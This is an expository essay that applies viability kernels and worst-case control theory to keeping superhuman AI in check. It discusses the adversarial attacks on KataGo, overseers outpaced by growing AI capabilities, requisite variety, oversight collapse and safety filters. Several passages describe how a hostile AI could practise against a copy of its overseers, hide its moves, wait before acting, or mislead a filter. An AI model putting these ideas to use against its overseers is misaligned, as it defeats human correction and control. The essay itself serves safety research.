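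The game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. The proof ran on dozens of computers, on and off, from 1989 to 2007. Some programs worked backwards from finished games to determine the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. Others searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose result was already known.

The researchers could leave most of the $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions unexamined, because a proof that a player can draw needs only one good reply to each move by the other side. As a result, the proof covers play from the normal starting position and leaves many other positions undecided. A player who follows it cannot lose, but one who makes a mistake may reach a position it doesn't cover.

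A superhuman agent playing by the rules could at best draw against a program that uses this proof. The agent might still beat most people, who start inside the kernel but don't know how to stay there.

### Safe strategies that the controller cannot find

Suppose the controller actually follows some rule $\mu$, perhaps the best one it has been able to find. The states from which this rule is safe are

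$$S(\mu) = \{x_0 \in K : \forall\,(w_0, w_1, \dots)\ \forall k \quad x_k \in K\}, \qquad u_k = \mu(x_k).$$

The worst-case kernel is the union of the sets $S(\mu)$ over all possible rules $\mu$, including rules nobody has thought of. For any one rule, $S(\mu)$ may therefore be much smaller than the kernel, or empty when the kernel is not.

The pedestrian in the car park, for example, has a safe strategy if the car's turning radius is 10 metres, the capture radius is 1 metre and he moves at half the car's speed. But if he panics and runs sideways when the car is still 8 metres away, the driver has time to steer towards him and can come within 64 centimetres. He was inside the kernel before he ran, and the mistake makes his capture certain.

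The angel problem shows how long it can take to find a safe rule. An angel of power 1,000 has a winning strategy, but nobody knew one until 2007. Before then, many people suggested that she score each position by which squares were destroyed and fly wherever the score was best. Conway explains how the devil beats such rules. If the score depends mainly on nearby damage, the devil builds an enormous horseshoe-shaped trap far to the north, then drives the angel into it by repeatedly destroying the square just south of her. If the score depends mainly on distant damage, he builds a smaller trap and drives her into it by destroying a single square far away. When a friend of Conway's devised a score that detected horseshoes of every size, Conway used a small horseshoe to drive the angel into a trap of a different shape.

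Conway and Andreas Blass also proved that an angel who always flies north loses, even if she has enough power to win without that restriction, because the rule makes her predictable. From any square, she can only reach squares inside a cone that widens to the north. The devil picks a line far ahead and destroys evenly spaced squares along the part she can still reach. As she gets closer, that part shrinks, so he can fill in more of the gaps and close them all before she arrives.

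Máthé's theorem proves that the devil has no winning strategy, and a general argument shows that one of the two players must have one, so the angel does. But Máthé describes an explicit strategy, keeping a hand on the wall, only for the game against the Nice Devil. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey, notes that Kloster's proof gives an explicit procedure for winning the original game. Gács's slides for a 2007 talk, also titled *The Angel wins*, illustrate how it works. The angel plans a path, and whenever the devil destroys too many squares close to it, she marks the area as closed and plans a path around it.

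The homicidal chauffeur game was harder to solve in full than it looked, since its state consists of only two numbers, the pedestrian's position relative to the car. Merz reports that people mistakenly believed for some time that little remained to be learned about the game. Twenty years after Isaacs posed the problem, Merz published more than 20 qualitatively different forms of the solution, which depend on the speeds and distances. He believed his list was complete but had no proof.

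### Superhuman Go programs that lost

Go programs show that even a player far stronger than any human may not have found a safe strategy. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has more than $10^{170}$ legal positions, which is far too many for the method that solved checkers.

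When the rules of Go forbid repeated positions and give one side an extra half point, every game ends with a winner. One player must therefore have a winning strategy from the empty board, though nobody knows what it is. For that player, the empty board is in the worst-case kernel.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

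The adversary beat KataGo without playing Go well in general. In its most effective attack, it let KataGo surround a group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, copied the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

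KataGo was typically far ahead before it lost the ring. A competent player could have won from its positions, so KataGo was inside the viability kernel and left it by its own mistake. The flaw in its rule never mattered against most opponents because they didn't know about it.

Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, released in 2024 and published in 2025. They trained new adversaries against each strengthened program.

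| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91 per cent |
| Several rounds of training against new adversaries | 81 per cent |
| A different type of neural network | 78 per cent |

Some of the defences worked against the old attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained to defeat them. Most of the new attacks were also variants of the trick with the ring, so the defences had fixed particular failures without removing the weakness that caused them.

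These experiments show that a program can be very strong on average while a large gap remains between $S(\mu)$ and the kernel, and that an opponent who searches for the gap can find it. They do not rule out a safe strategy, which certainly exists for one side in Go. The programs tested date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may do better.

This result does not clearly favour either side of the AI dispute. The adversary was the weaker Go player, so people might be able to exploit blind spots in a superhuman agent. But the adversary learned the weakness by playing huge numbers of practice games against a fixed copy of its opponent. An agent that could simulate its overseers' procedures in detail might practise against them in the same way. Overseers could practise against the agent only if they had a copy that behaved as the original would.

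### Where greater intelligence can matter

Greater intelligence cannot change a kernel whose disturbance set W and information are fixed. It can still matter if the opponent finds moves missing from the modelled W, if it has better information than the model allows, or if the controller cannot find its own safe strategy.

A move missing from the model can be quite ordinary. Suppose the turning radius is 10 metres, the capture radius is 1 metre and the pedestrian has half the car's speed. His guarantee holds because the capture radius is below the critical 1.28 metres. If the driver realises that opening a door extends the car's reach to 1.5 metres, the kernel is empty. The driver might also brake to turn more tightly, which Isaacs' model rules out by fixing the car's speed. Both moves change the game rather than improve the driver's play within it, so the proof of the pedestrian's guarantee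 no longer applies.

Checkers is safer from this kind of surprise because the rules specify every legal move. But the proof that a player can draw doesn't cover an opponent who tampers with the computer running the program. How completely anyone can list a superhuman agent's moves in the real world is therefore a separate problem from how well the agent would choose among them.

Which kernel applies depends on what each player knows when it moves. In the single-number system with $a = 2$, for instance, the controller can withstand pushes twice as large if it sees them before it moves. An opponent that learns to hide its moves, or to act faster than the controller can respond, can therefore empty the kernel without pushing any harder.

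Weintraub and colleagues report that Isaacs thought games with restricted information were the most vital area for future research. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies a pedestrian who can hide his top speed. He moves slowly at first, so the driver underestimates him, then speeds up at a well-chosen moment.

From some positions, this deception gains the pedestrian nothing. If the driver's best plan at either speed is to turn towards the pedestrian and then chase him in a straight line, Mahapatra and colleagues prove that the pedestrian lasts longer at the higher speed. From other positions, the driver should turn towards a slow pedestrian but away from a fast one, to gain room for another approach, so a driver who has misjudged the speed may turn the wrong way. In numerical examples, Mahapatra and colleagues find starting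 positions from which the deception delays capture. They assume that the driver can always catch the pedestrian eventually, which by Merz's condition requires a large enough capture radius, so their examples don't show that deception can prevent capture.

Hidden information does not always help even that much. In *Sneaky Angel and Devil Game* (Bernstein, Crone and colleagues, 2021), an angel of power 1 conceals her most recent moves, so the devil always sees her position a fixed number of turns late. The devil still wins, however long the delay. He first builds the corners of a very large box while the angel is too far away to interfere. When she heads for an open side, he fills in a stretch of wall around her last known position, wide enough to block every square she could have reached since he last saw her. Because the angel is slow and the board is infinite, he can handle a longer delay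 by using a larger box.

The third possibility, a controller that cannot find its safe strategy, depends on the controller's intelligence as well as the opponent's. An opponent gains from being clever only if the controller's rule has a flaw, and the controller can sometimes avoid flaws by staying where the right moves are easy to find. A checkers program that has stored the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer makes no mistakes once ten pieces remain, so it can try to exchange pieces and reach those positions early. Similarly, a controller might give up part of a large kernel that it doesn't understand and stay in a smaller set where it can prove that its rule works.

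## An opponent whose abilities grow during the game

A controller that starts inside the kernel can keep the system within its constraints against a perfect opponent as long as the opponent's set of moves stays fixed. But a superhuman agent might gain new moves, and so might the people trying to keep it within limits. Both sets would then depend on time, with U(t) containing the moves available to the controller at time t and W(t) containing those available to the opponent.

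The existing theory can handle an opponent whose abilities grow if we add time to the state. The limits on the opponent's abilities then depend on the state. The kernel consists of pairs of a position and a time, and a position that is safe at one time may be lost at another.

In the four-state game, suppose the opponent can subtract only 1 during the first hundred steps and 2 from then on. For the first hundred steps, the controller can hold any state by adding 1. After that, the state drops by 1 at every step, and the controller fails within four steps even from state 4. The worst-case kernel is therefore empty even at the start of the game.

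### A lead that lasts

The same thing can happen in continuous time. Let a point move on a line according to

$$\dot{x} = ax + u + w, \qquad |u| \le U(t),\quad |w| \le W(t),\quad a \ge 0,$$

where U(t) and W(t) now stand for the players' greatest strengths at time t, and K is the interval from $-L$ to $L$. Suppose that from some date $T$ on, the opponent is stronger by at least a fixed margin $m > 0$, so that $W(t) \ge U(t) + m$. Then no state in K is safe for ever, however weak the opponent is before $T$:

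1. Suppose the controller has kept the state in K until $T$.
2. From then on, the opponent pushes away from 0 at full strength, in either direction if the state is exactly at 0.
3. The controller can cancel at most U(t) of this push, and the drift $ax$ either points outwards or is zero.
4. The distance from 0 therefore grows at a rate of at least $m$.
5. The state has at most $L$ to travel, so it reaches the edge of K by $T + L/m$ and then crosses it.

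The worst-case kernel, also called the *infinite-horizon kernel*, is thus empty today, even if the controller sees each push in advance. A *finite-horizon kernel* contains the states from which the controller can stay in K until a given deadline. If the controller sees each push in advance and is at least as strong as the opponent until $T$, it can hold the state at 0 until then, so the kernel for any deadline up to $T$ is not empty.

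The proof requires $a$ to be zero or positive. If $a = -1$ and $L = 1$, a constant lead in strength of 0.5 pushes the state only as far as 0.5, where the drift back towards 0 cancels it. The opponent's lead must also not fade away. With $a = 0$, a lead that starts at 0.5 and halves every year moves the state by only about 0.72 in total. If the state is at 0 when the opponent draws ahead, the controller can then keep it between −1 and 1 forever.

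The proof also takes the schedules U(t) and W(t) as given. If the controller could use the early years to strengthen itself or to stop the opponent from growing stronger, the model should include those choices among the controller's moves. An empty kernel in the simpler model would not prove that the kernel is empty in the richer one. Surviving until a deadline can therefore be very valuable if the controller can use the time well.

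### Doubling every four months

Suppose the controller starts four times as strong as the opponent and doubles its strength every 12 months, while the opponent doubles every 4 months. With the opponent's initial strength as the unit and $t$ in years,

$$U(t) = 4 \cdot 2^t, \qquad W(t) = 2^{3t}.$$

| Years from the start | Controller's strength | Opponent's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
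| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 32 | 512 |

The controller starts four times stronger than the opponent, but the opponent catches up after one year, and its lead then grows without limit. The infinite-horizon viability kernel is therefore empty from the start, despite the controller's initial advantage.

With $a = 0$, we can work out how long the controller lasts. Its best plan is to have the state at 0 after one year. From then on, the opponent can move the state outwards by a distance of

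$$\int_1^t \left(2^{3s} - 4 \cdot 2^s\right) ds = \frac{(2^t - 2)^2\,(2^t + 4)}{3 \ln 2}.$$

If K runs from −1 to 1, this distance reaches the edge after about 16 months. The controller can bring every state in K to the middle during the first year, so the kernel is all of K for any deadline within those 16 months and empty for any later one. The controller survives only 22 months if K is ten times as wide, and 32 months if K is a hundred times as wide.

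A bigger head start doesn't help much either. A controller that starts $N$ times stronger is overtaken after $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ years, which is about 5 years for $N = 1{,}000$ and 10 years for $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. But if the controller could also double every 4 months, it would stay four times stronger forever and the kernel would never become empty. The kernel would also stay nonempty if the opponent's strength had a ceiling and the controller rose above it in time.

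These doubling times are invented, and published trends in AI capabilities cannot replace them. Those trends track measures such as test scores or the length of tasks a system can complete, whereas W(t) is the size of the push an opponent can give to a particular state, in the same units as the controller's push. A system that completes tasks twice as long does not necessarily push twice as hard, and nobody has measured the controller's push in matching units.

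Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss the same difficulty. They define a "capability–control gap" as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control it, but warn that the two quantities have no common scale. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of scale would affect how fast the gap seemed to grow. A combined score could also hide a critical weakness behind improvements elsewhere.

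Even with a common scale, comparing growth rates would not show whether control is adequate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a gap may widen for some time while staying within a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. In the example, the opponent's abilities grow faster throughout the first year, but it cannot yet force the state out of K.

### Requisite variety

Growth can also give an opponent more kinds of move without making any single move stronger. The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns this kind of growth. The *variety* of a set is the number of distinguishable possibilities in it, usually expressed as a logarithm. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and doubling the possibilities adds one bit.

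*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the law as an inequality. With $\beta$ for the last term, to avoid confusion with the constraint set, it is

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - \beta.$$

Here $V(D)$, $V(R)$ and $V(E)$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the regulator's responses and the outcomes. $\beta$ is buffering, which weakens disturbances without any response from the regulator, as insulation does in a heated room. In the earlier example with 12 moves and 3 responses, the variety of the outcomes is at least $\log_2 12 - \log_2 3 = 2$ bits, so there are at least four outcomes.

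*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies Ashby's ideas to AI agents, states the law in a stricter form: a regulator has complete control only if it has at least as much variety as its environment. Safety requires less, because K usually contains many acceptable outcomes. The law rules safety out only if $V(D) - V(R) - \beta$ is greater than the logarithm of the number of acceptable outcomes. Even when the law doesn't rule safety out, the controller may still lose because none of its responses, however many it has, is the right one.

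If the schedules in the doubling example were for the number of different moves instead of strength, the opponent would gain 3 bits a year and the controller 1. With eight acceptable outcomes and no buffering, the opponent could force a bad one after two and a half years. This assumes that every new move has a new effect, which is a strong assumption, as the example of the thousand wrong keys showed.

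*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to explain how people might lose control even to AI that is far from superintelligent. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Achieving goals requires, among other things, enough variety to deal with disturbances.

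A system's *intrinsic variety* is what it can do, and its *effective variety* is what it will do. A heater set by its owner never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety, and so does an army that has enough troops but has them in the wrong places. The law of requisite variety applies to effective variety. Intrinsic variety corresponds roughly to the control set U, and effective variety to the part of U that the controller's actual rule uses, so a controller can fall short even if U is large enough.

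Variety also has a time dimension. In one example, a security guard on patrol sees a particular entrance once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in. An opponent that learned to act faster could defeat this guard without any new kind of move. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* similarly argues that a regulator will fail if it cannot receive and send corrective signals fast enough, however good its strategy and however strong its actuators.

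Chin and colleagues argue that AI can change both sides of the inequality. It adds to people's variety when, for example, it lets non-programmers write software. But it also adds to the variety that institutions must handle. Fake evidence is easy to generate but hard for courts to check, and low-quality scientific papers arrive faster than moderators can review them. They suggest that in the extreme case AI could introduce more variety than any human system can handle.

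None of these examples involves an opponent that looks for a disturbance its victim cannot answer. Chin and colleagues leave such game-theoretic situations to further work. The law can still support a claim that the worst-case kernel is empty, but only if someone counts the distinct effects of the agent's moves and compares them with people's responses and the acceptable outcomes, which Chin and colleagues don't attempt.

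### Oversight that can collapse

In their preprint *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) turn requisite variety into a dynamic model. The paper concerns a *gate*, the supervisors and tools that permit or forbid an AI system's actions. Li and Lu call a system controllable if its gate holds, which is closer to staying in K than to controllability in control theory.

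Let $V_a$ be the variety of the system's behaviour and $V_c$ the variety that the gate can distinguish, both in bits. The gate covers everything the system does as long as $V_c$ is at least $V_a$. In a simplified form, their equation is

$$\dot{V}_c = \rho u - (\mu + \gamma)V_c.$$

Here $u$ is the effort people put into oversight and $\rho$ is the coverage each unit of effort produces. The rate $\mu$ describes ordinary decay, as staff leave and standards drift. The rate $\gamma$ is zero while the gate covers everything. When the gate falls behind, the supervisory apparatus starts to break down, and $\gamma$ jumps to a positive value $\gamma_0$.

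If $V_c$ has shrunk until it equals $V_a$, it must rise at least as fast as $V_a$ to avoid falling behind. Li and Lu's condition for oversight to hold is that it rises faster:

$$\frac{\mu V_a + \dot{V}_a}{\rho u} < 1.$$

The first term in the numerator is the rate at which effort must replace coverage lost to decay. The second is the rate at which the system's behaviour becomes more varied. Suppose that each year a gate gains 3 bits of coverage and loses a fifth of its coverage to decay, and that it faces a system with 8 bits of variety. If that variety grows by 1 bit a year, the ratio is $(1.6 + 1)/3 \approx 0.87$ and the gate holds. If it grows by 2 bits a year, the ratio is 1.2 and a gate with no spare coverage falls behind.

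If the system's variety has stopped growing at 10 bits and $\gamma_0$ is 0.3, a gate that covers everything settles at $3/0.2 = 15$ bits, while one that has fallen behind settles at $3/0.5 = 6$ bits because breakdown adds $\gamma_0$ to the decay rate. Both levels are stable, so which one the gate reaches depends on its history.

If a budget cut reduces the gain from 3 bits a year to 1, the gate drops from 15 bits to below 10 in about three and a half years. If the old budget is restored after that, the gate settles at 6 bits instead of 15. Recovery requires a gain of more than 5 bits a year, although more than 2 would have prevented the collapse. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. In Li and Lu's smoother version of the model, it appears only if the breakdown is strong enough and sets in abruptly enough.

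The growth term might seem to doom any gate in the long run, but Li and Lu put a ceiling on $V_a$:

$$V_a = \log_2(1 + MS) \le \log_2(1 + M).$$

$M$ is the scope of the tasks the system can work on, and its capability $S$ is the share of that scope it covers, from 0 to 1. As $S$ approaches 1, variety stops growing and the growth term disappears. Whether the gate can hold in the long run then depends only on $\mu \log_2(1+M)/(\rho u)$, not on how fast capability grew. But fast growth can still make the gate collapse before capability levels off.

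The long-run results differ because the opponent's lead grows without limit in the doubling example, while its variety has a ceiling in this model. That ceiling depends on $M$ staying fixed. Li and Lu treat scope as a product decision, but an agent that found ways to act outside its assigned tasks would enlarge $M$ on its own. If $M$ doubled every four months, the ceiling would rise by about 3 bits a year and eventually exceed any fixed budget.

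The model also predicts that the cost of oversight rises with the logarithm of scope, so each doubling of scope adds about the same amount. Li and Lu report that measured audit costs rise faster, as a power of scope, and that their formula will underestimate the cost when scope is large.

Evidence for the model as a whole is thin. Its key figure, which shows the oversight ratio crossing 1 as a small learning system grows, is labelled "Conceptual, not empirical". Li and Lu say that none of their claims has yet passed a test on a real system and that nobody has estimated the main parameters for a real organisation. They cite two trials in which single reviewers found between 21 and 30 per cent of errors. At those rates, a team would need 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss no more than 5 per cent of errors, while four large open-source software projects averaged about 1.3 reviewers per change.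 These results show that human review can be weak, but they don't measure how well anyone oversees an AI system.

The model also has no opponent. The system's variety grows, but not in a way that targets the gate, so a gate that covers 99 per cent of behaviour does well on average. A strategic agent would choose its behaviour from the 1 per cent that the gate doesn't cover.

### AI systems on the controller's side

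Whatever makes the opponent stronger might make the controller stronger too. LeCun's proposal that AI assistants should defend people amounts to a claim that U(t) will keep pace with W(t). Li and Lu hold $\rho$, the productivity of oversight, constant, but acknowledge that AI auditing might raise it as capabilities grow, in which case oversight could keep up indefinitely. They regard whether this will happen as an open question that only measurements on real systems can answer.

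The helpers may not need to be as capable as the opponent. If they trail it by a year and capabilities double every four months, each helper is an eighth as strong. Eight of them would match the opponent if their strengths added up, and eight would remain enough as long as the lag stayed at a year. But strengths often don't add up; for example, eight weak chess players who consult each other don't play as well as a grandmaster.

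*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, describes the management theorist Stafford Beer's two ways of satisfying Ashby's law. An organisation can amplify its own variety or reduce the variety that reaches it. AI helpers amplify the organisation's variety, while restricting what an agent may do reduces the variety that reaches the organisation and relies less on the helpers.

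The main objection is that people must be able to trust the helpers, since one that changes sides, like a seized actuator, both weakens the controller and strengthens the opponent. Suppose people have a strength of 1, each helper has a strength of 1 and the opponent has a strength of 6. With nine helpers, the controller can still match the opponent if two change sides, and with 99 it can do so if 47 change sides. However many helpers it adds, it will be weaker than the opponent if half of them change sides.

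Losses on that scale would be unlikely if helpers failed independently, but they may share the same flaw. Chin and colleagues warn that people are handing decisions to a few broadly similar models that are trained on overlapping data and have the same blind spots. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies held 88 per cent of the market for selling businesses access to language models. If all the helpers were copies of one model, a flaw that made one change sides could make them all do so at once.

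They also describe a trade-off in giving a subordinate more freedom, which helps it deal with surprises but creates more ways for it to work against its superior's goals. Rules that keep it working toward those goals reduce its effective variety. A tightly restricted subordinate may therefore be too weak to stop the opponent, and one that is strong enough may need its own overseer.

Li and Lu go further and require the gate to be independent of the system it guards. They compare this to engineering practice, citing the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose safety interlock failed after designers moved it into the machine's own software. In their view, training a system to accept correction makes it more likely to obey the gate but does not make the gate independent. A helper built from the same model as the opponent would raise the same concern.

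People can use a helper without fully trusting it. If the helper proposes a safe strategy together with a proof, people can check the proof with a simple program, so the helper's honesty matters little. This works only if checking is much easier than finding the answer and people have stated the problem correctly. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that people don't need to review every action themselves if permissions are limited and the most consequential actions need independent authorisation.

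Relying on helpers can also weaken the people they help. Chin and colleagues cite research suggesting that endoscopists who continually used AI became worse at detecting adenomas, a kind of growth. They also cite the payments company Klarna, which let an AI assistant handle two-thirds of its customer service chats, shrank its workforce, and later resumed hiring after admitting it had gone too far. A controller that switched off an untrustworthy helper might therefore be weaker than before it had one. Chin and colleagues therefore recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback.

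### Settling for probable safety

Someone who thinks the worst-case kernel is empty can still aim for probable safety, a rule that keeps the state in K for ever with high probability. If $p_k$ is the chance of a fatal failure in year $k$, given survival until then, the chance of surviving for ever is

$$P = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

If every $p_k$ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. The sum can be infinite even if the risk falls towards zero, as it does when the risk in year $k$ is 1 per cent divided by $k$.

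| Risk in year $k$ | Survival after 100 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by $k$ | 95% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, the probability of surviving for ever is zero, but the probability of surviving to a given time takes about $10^{30}$ years to fall to one half. Requiring survival for ever can therefore be a strict criterion. Anyone who cares about the next million years has little reason to strongly prefer the last row, since the middle row still gives about an 87 per cent chance of surviving that long.

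A 1 per cent risk in the first year can also reflect uncertainty about a fixed fact. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a safeguard is flawless and a 10 per cent chance that it has a defect with a one in ten chance of causing a fatal failure each year. The risk in the first year is again 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving for ever is 90 per cent. Compounding the first year's risk over a century would overstate the danger, because each safe year makes it less likely that the safeguard has a defect.

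Against an opponent that chooses its moves, the controller needs another source of favourable odds, such as acting at random and keeping the choice secret. The guard who tossed a coin between two doors was certain to lose eventually because the risk never fell. Suppose instead that the building has 100 doors in the first round and twice as many in each later round, and that the guard can always block all but one. If the guard picks the open door at random and the intruder can try only one door per round, the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each round. The guard then survives for ever with a probability of about 98 per cent, however clever the intruder is.

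The worst-case kernel in this game is empty, because for any rule the guard follows, some sequence of doors lets the intruder out. Safety can therefore be likely in some games where it cannot be guaranteed. But the guard must keep growing to block about twice as many doors each round. If the intruder's number of tries also doubles each round, the risk stays at 1 per cent per round and the guard eventually loses. If the intruder can predict the guard's random choice, or read it from a computer it has broken into, it gets out in the first round.

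A good safety record is weak evidence about an opponent whose abilities are still growing. In the doubling example, the controller could hold the state at 0 for the whole first year and have a perfect record, even though no state was safe in the long run. An opponent that expected to overtake the controller would also have a reason to wait, so the record might look the same whether the opponent was harmless or waiting.

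## Safe sets computed for AI systems

The examples so far have used states such as a position, a speed or a temperature. An AI system that talks to people or operates a computer has no such obvious state, so researchers must define one before they can compute a safe set. Most who have tried also make the AI the controller and give it the task of keeping people from harm.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, illustrate the theory with a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. If the chatbot only tells the child to take a bowl, nothing bad happens at once, but she may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot tells her from the start to take a microwave-safe bowl. Like platoon B on the motorway, the child counts as the opponent even though she means no harm.

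### The AI as controller

The chatbot can't observe the kitchen or the child's thoughts, so Bajcsy and Fisac define safety over the AI's internal state $z$. They call $z$ an *information state* because it sums up what the AI has learned about the world and the person. For a chatbot, $z$ could be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation so far.

The failure set $F$ contains the information states in which the AI judges that it may already have failed to protect a critical need, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The constraint set K is everything outside $F$. The designers also choose a set $\hat{A}(z)$ of the actions that a person might take when the AI's state is $z$. It can contain every possible human action, or it can leave some out, such as harming oneself knowingly. The maximal safe set is then

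$$\Omega^* = \{z_0 : \exists\,\pi\ \ \forall\,h\ \ \forall t \ge 0 \quad z_t \notin F\},$$

where $\pi$ is a policy for the AI and $h$ is any human policy that stays within $\hat{A}$. This is the worst-case kernel with information states in place of physical ones.

To compute it, Bajcsy and Fisac use a margin $\ell(z)$, which measures how far $z$ is from failure and is negative inside $F$. The value function

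$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{h}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

gives the closest approach to failure when the AI does its best and the person does the worst thing allowed. The safe set consists of the states where $V$ is zero or more.

In the step-by-step equation for $V$, the AI commits first, as in the worst-case kernel, but the equation averages over what the AI may observe next. If two observations are equally likely and lead to values of 3 and −1, the average is 1, even though the second leads to failure. A guarantee that covers every observation would need the minimum instead.

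### The safety filter

An AI that cared only about safety would be of little use, and Bajcsy and Fisac point out that one could get the same safety by never turning it on. They propose to let the AI pursue its task and to add a *safety filter* with three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid failure;
- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the action that the AI proposes;
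- an intervention rule, which lets the action through if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it, for instance with the fallback's action.

By their theorem, the information state never enters $F$ if the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback and the person's actions stay within $\hat{A}$. This holds whatever policy the AI follows in its task.

Suppose the fallback could keep the present state safe. If the proposed action passes the check, the fallback could keep the next state safe too. If the action fails the check, the filter uses the fallback, which leads to another state that the fallback can keep safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The fallback doesn't have to be the best possible, although a poor one makes the filter intervene more often and confines the AI to a smaller set of states. But the monitor has to predict correctly what the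 fallback can do.

Bajcsy and Fisac outline how a filter could be developed but do not present a working one. They expect that learned components will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare but disastrous failures would remain possible.

### A learned guardrail for language models

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their safe set is defined without an opponent, so it is a viability kernel. They mention that an information state could be compatible with several states of the world, which would require a worst-case version, but they do not develop it.

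ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to estimate how close to failure the system will come after each possible action. The monitor and the fallback both use these estimates. In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead, based only on a written description of the scene.

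| System that steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models had no training for the task, and newer models might do better. The filter in the top row is a learned approximation, and some of its failures may have started from positions from which no driver could have recovered.

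ReGuard's weak point is its monitor, which caught only 56 per cent of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. The theorem applies only if the monitor catches all such actions, so it gives no guarantee for ReGuard, and the figures in the table are measurements.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a more conventional guardrail that flags dangerous actions and stops. It had the lowest failure rate when it supervised other models, but only because the simulation ended whenever it flagged an action, whereas a real car at speed would keep moving. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the guardrail checked only one step ahead and flagged danger too late for the car to recover.

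In a second test, an AI shopper had a few steps to bring a full cart under a 50-dollar budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The base model from which Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard succeeded with five.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. When the driver followed only urgent advice, ReGuard's advice raised the share of successful trips from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, but 57.1 per cent of trips still failed. ReGuard was given the correct steering action in advance, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

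### Robots against opponents

The controller in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) faces an opponent whose objective is to defeat it. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The theoretical part concerns a *perfect* filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action is safe if it keeps the robot inside its worst-case kernel whatever the opponent does at that moment. A robot that starts in its kernel and uses this filter therefore stays there against any opponent.

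Wu and colleagues prove that the filter doesn't make the robot easier to beat, provided the opponent also restricts itself to safe actions. Their result concerns Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe strategies. A perfect filter allows every safe strategy, so a player who could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game could do the same in the filtered game.

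The filter as built is a learned approximation. Its fallback was trained in simulation against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, and the robot was then trained to play with the filter in place.

| Game | Won or completed the task | No safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, both robots attack | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Simulation, one attacks and one defends | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Real robot attacks a human | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
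| Real robot defends against a human | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

If the filter were perfect and play started inside the kernel, every entry in the last column would be 100 per cent, whichever playing strategy the filter was applied to. In the simulated game of attack and defence, Wu and colleagues applied their filter to four strategies trained without it, and the share of games with no violation ranged from 69.1 to 76.6 per cent. The filter did not improve the safety of one strategy, which had been safe in 69.7 per cent of games without it.

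Unlike the perfect filter, the learned filter therefore depends on the cooperation of the strategy it supervises, which would be a serious weakness if that strategy were hostile. An adversary trained against a fixed copy of the filter could search for unsafe actions that the filter lets through, as the adversary in the Go experiments did for blind spots in KataGo. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed when the filter is imperfect.

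### Exchanging the roles

In the dispute about superhuman AI, people are the controller and the AI is the opponent. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem covers part of this case, with a filter as the controller and the task policy behind it as the opponent, because it holds for any task policy, including a malicious one. They suggest that a filter could help against an intentionally misaligned AI, as long as no one can remove or alter the filter without authorization. But in their design, the filter reads the situation from the internal state of the model whose actions it checks, so a hostile model might be able to mislead it.

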